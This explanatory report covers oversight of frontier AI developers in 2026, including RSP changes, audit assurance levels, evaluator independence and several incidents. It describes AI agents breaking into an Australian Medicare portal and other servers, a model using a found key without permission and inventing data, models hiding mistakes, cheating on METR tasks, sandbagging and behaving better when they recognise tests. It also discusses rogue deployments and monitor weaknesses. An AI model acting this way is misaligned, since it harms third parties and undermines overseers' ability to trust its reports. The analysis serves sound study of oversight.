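Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some of them now consider such commitments from any laboratory worthless. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the pledge was always conditional. Since its second version, the policy had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. But this exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that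 the pledge was binding.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to view it more favourably. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't honour. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, and that it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. The new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must give an overall assessment of risk and the reasoning behind decisions to proceed, and can cover models that only staff use. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company will grade itself on but is not bound to meet.

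Anthropic tells the public more in these documents than most developers do, but it still assesses most of its own work. Its policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges the report to be heavily redacted. The policy defines "highly capable" as able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

Anthropic also changed some thresholds. Under the old policy, a model that could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would have required the company to make a case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. The equivalent threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and making that case is now a recommendation to the industry. The new policy also dropped references to cyber operations, which had only ever been under assessment.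 Five months later, Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models. None was a catastrophe of the kind the policy addresses, but the timing gives some reason to doubt that a company can choose well which risks to watch.

Coglianese and Lazer's model of when companies carry out their plans fits the episode fairly well. Anthropic says it could put the 2025 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but might not be able to do the same for the next level. It kept the affordable commitments and withdrew the one that could have put it behind its competitors. The several weeks of paused work in August fit the model less well, since no pledge required them. But the pause came after public embarrassment, while OpenAI was also holding back. A company that can manage a short pause in those conditions might not manage a long one while its competitors continue.

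California might not have been able to enforce the old pledge either. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so it can promise more in its voluntary policy than in the document the state is most likely to enforce.

### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight promises they signed up to under the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. For the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

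A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. Some of those companies may have excellent security that they prefer not to describe, and they have decent reasons for this, since the details could help attackers. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. The difference may not matter much to the public, because a promise that no outsider can check provides little assurance.

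Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the written policies instead. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent, so companies could close a good part of the shortfall with practices already in use. The researchers come from SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, and a tougher or more lenient grader could easily have produced different totals. A high score would also not show that a company follows its framework.

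The two studies make it hard to argue that voluntary promises are enough, because companies mostly gave outsiders little reason to believe they had kept commitments that were expensive or difficult to observe. However, neither study measures whether safeguards work, and both predate the events of 2026.

### Telling the people affected

A company can fix its own systems quickly but still be slow to tell anyone else what happened. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it found a way to run commands on the server and read non-public files. The dates below come mostly from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside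 OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
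| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government rated the impact as low, but the delay was more serious. OpenAI took eight weeks to discover the breach, in a review it had started after the attack on Hugging Face. It then took another 29 days to report the breach, and sent the report to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. During those 29 days the portal stayed online, and its owner was unaware of a flaw that OpenAI knew about.

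Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to give people partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The agency could have closed the portal with very few of the facts, although wanting to be accurate is a respectable motive and a false alarm can do harm. Information Age reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so Services Australia depended entirely on hearing from the company that had broken in.

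The government did not move especially fast either, as the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. The agency's head of information security told a minister's office that he would try to get OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A victim may want silence as much as the company does, so a rule that leaves publication to the two of them will tend to produce late and sparse reports.

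If the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 17 August, more than three weeks before its email. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that such reports go to the authorities, not the public. They may also leave out misbehaviour that causes no breach or measurable harm. The article's example is a dormant German wiki that OpenAI agents had filled with posts. No American law required OpenAI to disclose this, according to Fortune (2026), although the European Commission received a report.

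On 16 September OpenAI introduced its own disclosure process. Any employee can flag a case, and technical staff decide whether to publish it (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI publishes cases that are ready within six business days, and those needing a closer look within 12. Complicated cases, particularly those involving third parties, follow a slower track, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. The Medicare breach would presumably have been one of these complicated cases.

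OpenAI published six cases along with the new process. In one, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training left themselves notes to hide mistakes from users and invent missing data. These notes appeared in roughly 2 per cent of the model's internal summaries. In another, a model found a password-like key in a public code repository, used it without permission and then made up the figures it failed to find. The cases are useful warnings to other developers, but OpenAI says they are individual examples and don't measure how often its models misbehave, so readers cannot tell from them whether the problem is growing.

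OpenAI seems to have improved at notifying victims. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in training in real time and notifies affected parties before it fully understands what happened. It had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is only one case, based on the company's own account, and it occurred while the company was under parliamentary scrutiny. Kwon also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting.

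### When the regulator relied on Boeing's engineers

American aviation has relied on company engineers for much longer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new type of airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed these employees itself. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the work of about 1,500 of them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the checking itself would take the agency roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

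Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and the program repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it. Boeing had made the system considerably more powerful during development without fully updating the documents it gave the FAA. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf.

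The House of Representatives' transport committee reported further failures in September 2020. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, although the company's safety case assumed about four. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In 2017 Boeing learned that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. It scheduled the repair for 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. Boeing also had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

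In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing representatives who responded had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had the expertise and some of the crucial facts, but they stayed with people who had reasons not to pass them on. The regulator also failed on its own account. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an unrepaired fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, and it let the aircraft keep flying.

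In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA the power to approve the people inside a company who do its checking. The act also protects their right to talk to the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work risk penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates certain critical assessments, it must examine the assumptions about how people will react. An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit that does this checking, which reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate but did not eliminate them.

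Most of these measures would make sense for a developer's internal auditors and safety staff. Giving them a right to contact the regulator without going through management would require little, and it could have helped anyone at OpenAI who thought in mid-August that Services Australia should be told.

AI development differs from the Boeing case in three ways. The FAA delegated a power it already had, under detailed standards built up over decades, and it could ground the fleet. American AI developers approve their own models for release without a public body having delegated that authority to them. Boeing's engineers also knew what MCAS was programmed to do, so the company could have told the regulator. Anthropic's staff did not know how Mythos 5 would behave in a badly configured test, so they could not have disclosed it beforehand. Finally, an airliner's design changes slowly after approval,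 while a developer may alter a model or its safeguards every few weeks, which is too often for a procedure like the FAA's.

Accidents are also much easier to see in aviation. When an airliner crashes, it is public knowledge by the evening, and investigators who don't work for the manufacturer recover the flight recorders. The Medicare portal kept running after the breach, and its owner didn't notice the breach for 12 weeks.

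## What independent assessors can establish

Unlike crash investigators, people who assess AI developers mostly see what the company agrees to show them, so what they can conclude depends heavily on their access. It also depends on the type of assessment, because at least four types are called "audits" and they need different evidence.

| Job | Question | Main evidence | A conclusion it can support |
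|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a model | What can this model do, and what does it tend to do? | The model itself, ideally with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible | "We found no sign that this version can do X" |
| Reviewing a developer's risk report | Does the developer's argument hold up? | The unredacted report and the data behind it | "The evidence does not support the conclusion" |
| Auditing an organisation | Does the company do what it claims, across all its models? | Logs, decision records, interviews, internal models | "The company followed its release rules in the cases we checked" |
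| Investigating an incident | What happened, and why? | Transcripts, staff, training data, the models involved | "This kind of training probably caused it" |

Evaluating a model requires less access than other kinds of assessment. Evaluators can give it tasks through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests) and score the results. Those results apply to the version they tested and reveal little about how the company uses the model.

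An independent reviewer can check whether the argument in a company's risk report supports its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had ignored the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. It found Anthropic's case inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough and nobody had publicly reported the model automating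 a whole field.

Auditors of an organisation have to look beyond any single model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is right about the part an auditor examined but misleading about the company as a whole. An auditor might test the flagship product and never hear about a research model that staff use with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter after the test, or combine individually safe parts into an unsafe agent. It might also protect customer accounts well but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had checked.

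The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for investigating AI incidents. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as training that had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix addresses it. They would need to interview staff, search the training data and run the same models again in similar situations. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner. Even a thorough investigation of one failure may not show how many others have gone unnoticed.

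### The four AI Assurance Levels

At higher AI Assurance Levels (AALs), auditors verify more claims themselves instead of taking them on trust. The costs below are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
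| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of the main systems, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models including their weights, any process or person, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
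| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat |

Suppose a developer claims that any model able to break into servers runs only on machines with no internet connection. At AAL-1, auditors could spend a few weeks testing one model and establish that it has this ability, so the rule applies to it. They would read the isolation policy and get a written statement that engineers follow it. They would notice if the policy did not exist, but they would probably miss a test machine connected to the internet by mistake, or a second model with the same ability.

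AAL-2 auditors would have months to compare the policy with what engineers do. They would examine samples of logs, read about past incidents and interview the people who run the tests. This should expose a habit of ignoring the policy, but could easily miss a rare lapse. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts. Auditors who drew 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of picking any of the three, and would have needed to read about 29,000 for an even chance. Checking the network settings would have been much quicker, but the auditors might not have thought to do it.

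At AAL-3, auditors would have their own continuous monitoring, which could alert them when a test machine gained a connection. They would also track the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undeclared training run. Their finding could therefore cover all the company's models and stay current, as long as the company had not tampered with the monitoring.

AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company has plenty of money and is determined to cheat. They would use records that nobody can alter unnoticed, test samples of hardware for tampering, arrive unannounced and pay whistleblowers for information about undeclared computing. Several teams would work independently of one another. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and think it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

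*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) considered AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI's embedded assessments provide access closer to AAL-2, but each covers a fairly narrow question.

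The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not feasible in January, mainly because the tools were missing. Auditors couldn't rule out a hidden training run because it is technically hard to account for all of a company's computing. Researchers had tried secure environments that protect both the company's model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems that no customer was using. AAL-4 also needs ways to prove what ran on a chip even if the company tries to fake the evidence. Companies would have to let outsiders inspect a model's weights, which they rarely do, and at AAL-3 someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, with considerable uncertainty and only if large investments began soon. Cost looks like a smaller obstacle, since an audit at $5 million a year would take about 1 per cent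 of revenue from the smallest company that counts as large under the American state laws.

Auditors need these levels mostly to support favorable findings, because unfavorable ones require much less evidence. A single transcript of a model breaking into a third party's server would disprove the developer's claim, even if an AAL-1 auditor found it on the first day.

### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

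METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is probably the closest anyone has come to auditing several frontier developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that did not need their approval.

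The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

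The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their instructions, deceived people or both. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* adds that agents cheated in 16 per cent of the successful runs on METR's hardest tasks. METR put little weight on artificial tests of whether models are inclined to misbehave. It concluded that agents facing a hard task routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

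On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had weaknesses.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes a second exercise, covering August to October.

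This is a more useful conclusion than "the model passed", because it puts an upper bound on the danger and covers models that the public could not yet use. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than tests tied to a product launch. But the first exercise covered a single month and relied partly on the companies' own answers, so it probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so readers can't tell which one most needs to improve.

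### Measuring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and tried to estimate its time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

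| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring cheating attempts has a problem. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work for one person.

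The highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under the three scoring rules is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. A law that applied above a 100-hour horizon would cover the model under only one of the three rules.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and OpenAI provided much of the other evidence. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

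METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This argument is slightly uncomfortable, but it makes more sense if assessors can also measure what the monitoring misses. They could plant known misbehaviour and count how much goes undetected, as Braithwaite's drug company inspectors did with weak samples. METR says a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

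### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists several examples. In September 2025, Apollo found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness of tests and sometimes deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). In May 2026, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

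Apollo reported in July that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their commercial models increases reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. Visible misbehaviour is falling in frontier models, but this could mean either that they are better behaved or that they have become better at producing what graders reward.

Test recognition can make a pass much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in one in ten of the situations it thinks are real, and never when it recognises a test. Evaluators put it through 50 scenarios. If it recognises none of them, its chance of a clean pass is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If it recognises nine in ten, its chance of misbehaving in each scenario falls to 1 per cent, and its chance of a clean pass rises to 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent.

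If the evaluators began with probability *p* that the model was dangerous, and a dangerous model passes with probability *q* while a safe one always passes, the probability after a pass is:

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

A pass would lower the probability from 20 per cent to about 0.1 per cent if the model recognised none of the tests, but only to about 13 per cent if it recognised most of them. These numbers are invented and real scenarios are not independent, but adding more scenarios of the same recognisable kind would do little good.

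A failed test can also be harder to interpret if the model recognized that it was being tested, because it may do something in an exercise that it would not do for real. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. Anthropic at first explained its models' break-ins roughly this way, but later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

Assessors have some ways to check whether a model is failing on purpose, though none is complete. One is to read the model's reasoning for signs of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also increased METR's confidence in the results, so that confidence depended partly on the company's word.

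Assessors can also look at what happens in real use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it worried that the alignment results were less reliable because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use is reasonable for a review, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

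Comparing a new model with older ones can give false reassurance. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier OpenAI models it tested. But if all of these models detect when they are being tested, they could look equally safe only because they behave better during tests.

### How long a finding lasts

A developer can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by rewriting its standing instructions, giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. People also find new uses for it. An assessor's finding can therefore become outdated even if the version number stays the same.

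According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's *Updates* dates its review of the misalignment section to 20 October, 67 days after the report came out, and its review of the section on automated research to 5 November, 83 days after. In the meantime, METR evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release. The reviews can still improve the next report, but readers who wanted an outside opinion on Anthropic's latest models got one mostly about older ones.

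Brundage and colleagues want each finding to have conditions attached. For the isolation claim, these might include the models covered, the network settings of the test machines and a rule that nobody can grant an exception without the security team's approval. If the developer trained a more capable model or changed the settings, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody checked again. Anthropic had already done something similar in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, where it claimed that its assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope.

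Attaching conditions to a finding helps only if someone checks that they still hold. The rud.is post also reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after disclosing that it had failed for 11 months to notice a gap in a classifier, an automated filter. If the finding had depended on the classifier working, that condition would have failed at the start of those 11 months, but the finding would have remained in force because nobody knew about the gap.

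For this reason, Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how fast the things being checked change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would continuously track things like settings, filters and the model's behaviour through its API. For the isolation claim, that would mean an annual review of who can approve exceptions, a new check whenever a model became better at hacking, and an alarm on the network connection. Illinois's yearly audits cover only the slowest of these checks.

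Suppose a developer makes one significant change a week, and each has a 2 per cent chance of invalidating an audit finding. The finding then has about a 59 per cent chance of still holding after six months, and 35 per cent after a year. The real rate is unknown and varies between findings, so a single expiry date for a whole audit makes little sense.

The field has not yet agreed on what counts as a significant change. In aviation, a company must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements, but airlines and manufacturers change much more slowly than AI developers. Auditors will have time for little else if every new filter setting triggers a review, but developers will probably call most changes minor if they decide which ones matter. The EU code's exception for comparably safe models may tempt them to do the same.

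### Do audits give false comfort?

Critics worry that a favourable audit will make people trust a company more than the evidence justifies, and financial auditing gives them good reason. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and the profession still struggles with the "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors promise much less. The gap could be wider in AI, because an AAL-1 audit can't detect deliberate concealment at all, but journalists will probably report that the company "passed". Auditors may also come to focus on whatever is easiest to document, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn of "compliance theater".

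The main proposed solution is to print the assurance level and the limits of the audit on every report. This should help insurers, regulators and large customers, who have specialists to read it. Most other people won't know what AAL-1 means, and may reasonably assume that an audited model is safe.

Without independent assessors, the public would have only the company's own account. METR's reviews found a miscounted survey answer, a missing argument and misbehaviour that Anthropic had overlooked in its own assessment. None of this required a certificate, which suggests that audits are currently more valuable for finding faults than for declaring a company safe.

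False comfort becomes a greater danger when passing an audit brings rewards. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will help companies win government contracts, get insurance and show in court that they took reasonable care. These rewards could persuade developers to take part, but if companies get the same legal protection from an AAL-1 audit as from an AAL-2 audit, few will pay for AAL-2. Courts and buyers should give little credit for a low-level audit, and none for an audit whose conditions no longer hold.

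Auditors also need to be able to decline to reach a conclusion. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and financial auditors can withhold an opinion when they lack evidence. If a developer denies access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to infer that the missing evidence is unfavorable, so that a company cannot improve its result by hiding the worst evidence.

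## Who chooses, pays and can silence the assessor

A company may not invite back an assessor that assumes the worst about missing evidence. No American law now in force requires a frontier developer to let assessors in, so the developer usually sets the terms. An assessor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, what it may see, whom it may speak to, and who decides what it publishes. Terms that protect independence in one of these ways may not protect it in the others. For example, a non-profit that takes no fee may see only the documents a company picks out, and a contractor who sees everything may have no right to publish.

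Until recently the arrangements were loose. The early statement *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described informal trials for which companies had provided some non-public access and computing credits. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reported outsiders' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant". Under industry guidance in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), developers could bring in assessors at the times and depths likely to be most informative.

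The break-ins of summer 2026 made this harder to defend. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in private talks both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, which is its standard practice, and was not asking to approve whole reports.

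The companies had reason to fear that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals, since METR works with several developers and is itself a target for attackers. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But two of the precautions under discussion could have done damage. Having company employees watch the assessors at work would discourage staff from speaking frankly. Barring assessors embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time could leave some developers without one. If six developers each needed an assessor and only four assessors were good enough, two developers would go without.

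### The minimum conditions and the two arrangements

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would benefit from better terms. The signatories want meaningful independence, several assessors with different expertise, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a senior employee doing similar work.

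Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had brought in a team from METR. OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the two arrangements with the letter.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The company, from bodies it does not own, govern or do much other business with | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members |
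| Who pays | Anyone, if payment does not depend on the findings | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models | METR takes no fee; OpenAI supplies tools and computing to Apollo and Transluce |
| What it may see | What senior risk staff see, except sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records that bear on an agreed question |
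| Whom it may speak to | Relevant staff, one to one, and the board | Staff, who may treat the team much like colleagues | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Who controls publication | The assessor, after time-limited redactions for listed reasons | METR, after redactions in narrow categories | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions and with some further limits |

METR's position at Anthropic is strong by the standards of the field. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can demand redactions only in predefined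 categories, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Earlier in the year, METR had worked from much less information. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had a version of Anthropic's report with five redacted passages restored, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers in that position have to know what to ask, while a team with internal access can come across things it wouldn't have thought to ask about.

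The exclusion of model architecture is the main gap in METR's access, and it goes beyond the exceptions in the letter. Some details of architecture matter for safety. For example, if a new design moved part of a model's reasoning out of written text, monitors that read the text would become less useful. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because the assessors may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Anthropic has also separated the team from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. This protects the company's secrets but leaves few people who can check the team's reasoning.

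Anthropic's other assessors have fewer rights than METR, which is alone in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where assessors do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says new assessors need time to learn how its models work, and Reuters reports that it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review. There is some sense in this, since a newcomer can make embarrassing mistakes, but readers should treat a favourable report from this tier with caution. If ten assessors wrote reports and the company blocked the three most critical, the public would see seven reassuring reports and not know that any were missing.

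The company compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't replace them with ones it prefers. METR's rights, by contrast, come from an agreement with the company it examines.

OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to meeting the letter's call for several organisations, although Goodfire is an awkward fit. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Its refusal suggests that it wants to stay independent, but most readers would want to know about OpenAI's interest before relying on Goodfire's opinion of OpenAI's models.

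### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would follow Anthropic in opening itself to outside evaluators and would give them "employee-like access". Many safety researchers said in November that OpenAI had delivered much less, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessments were very narrow in scope, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages.

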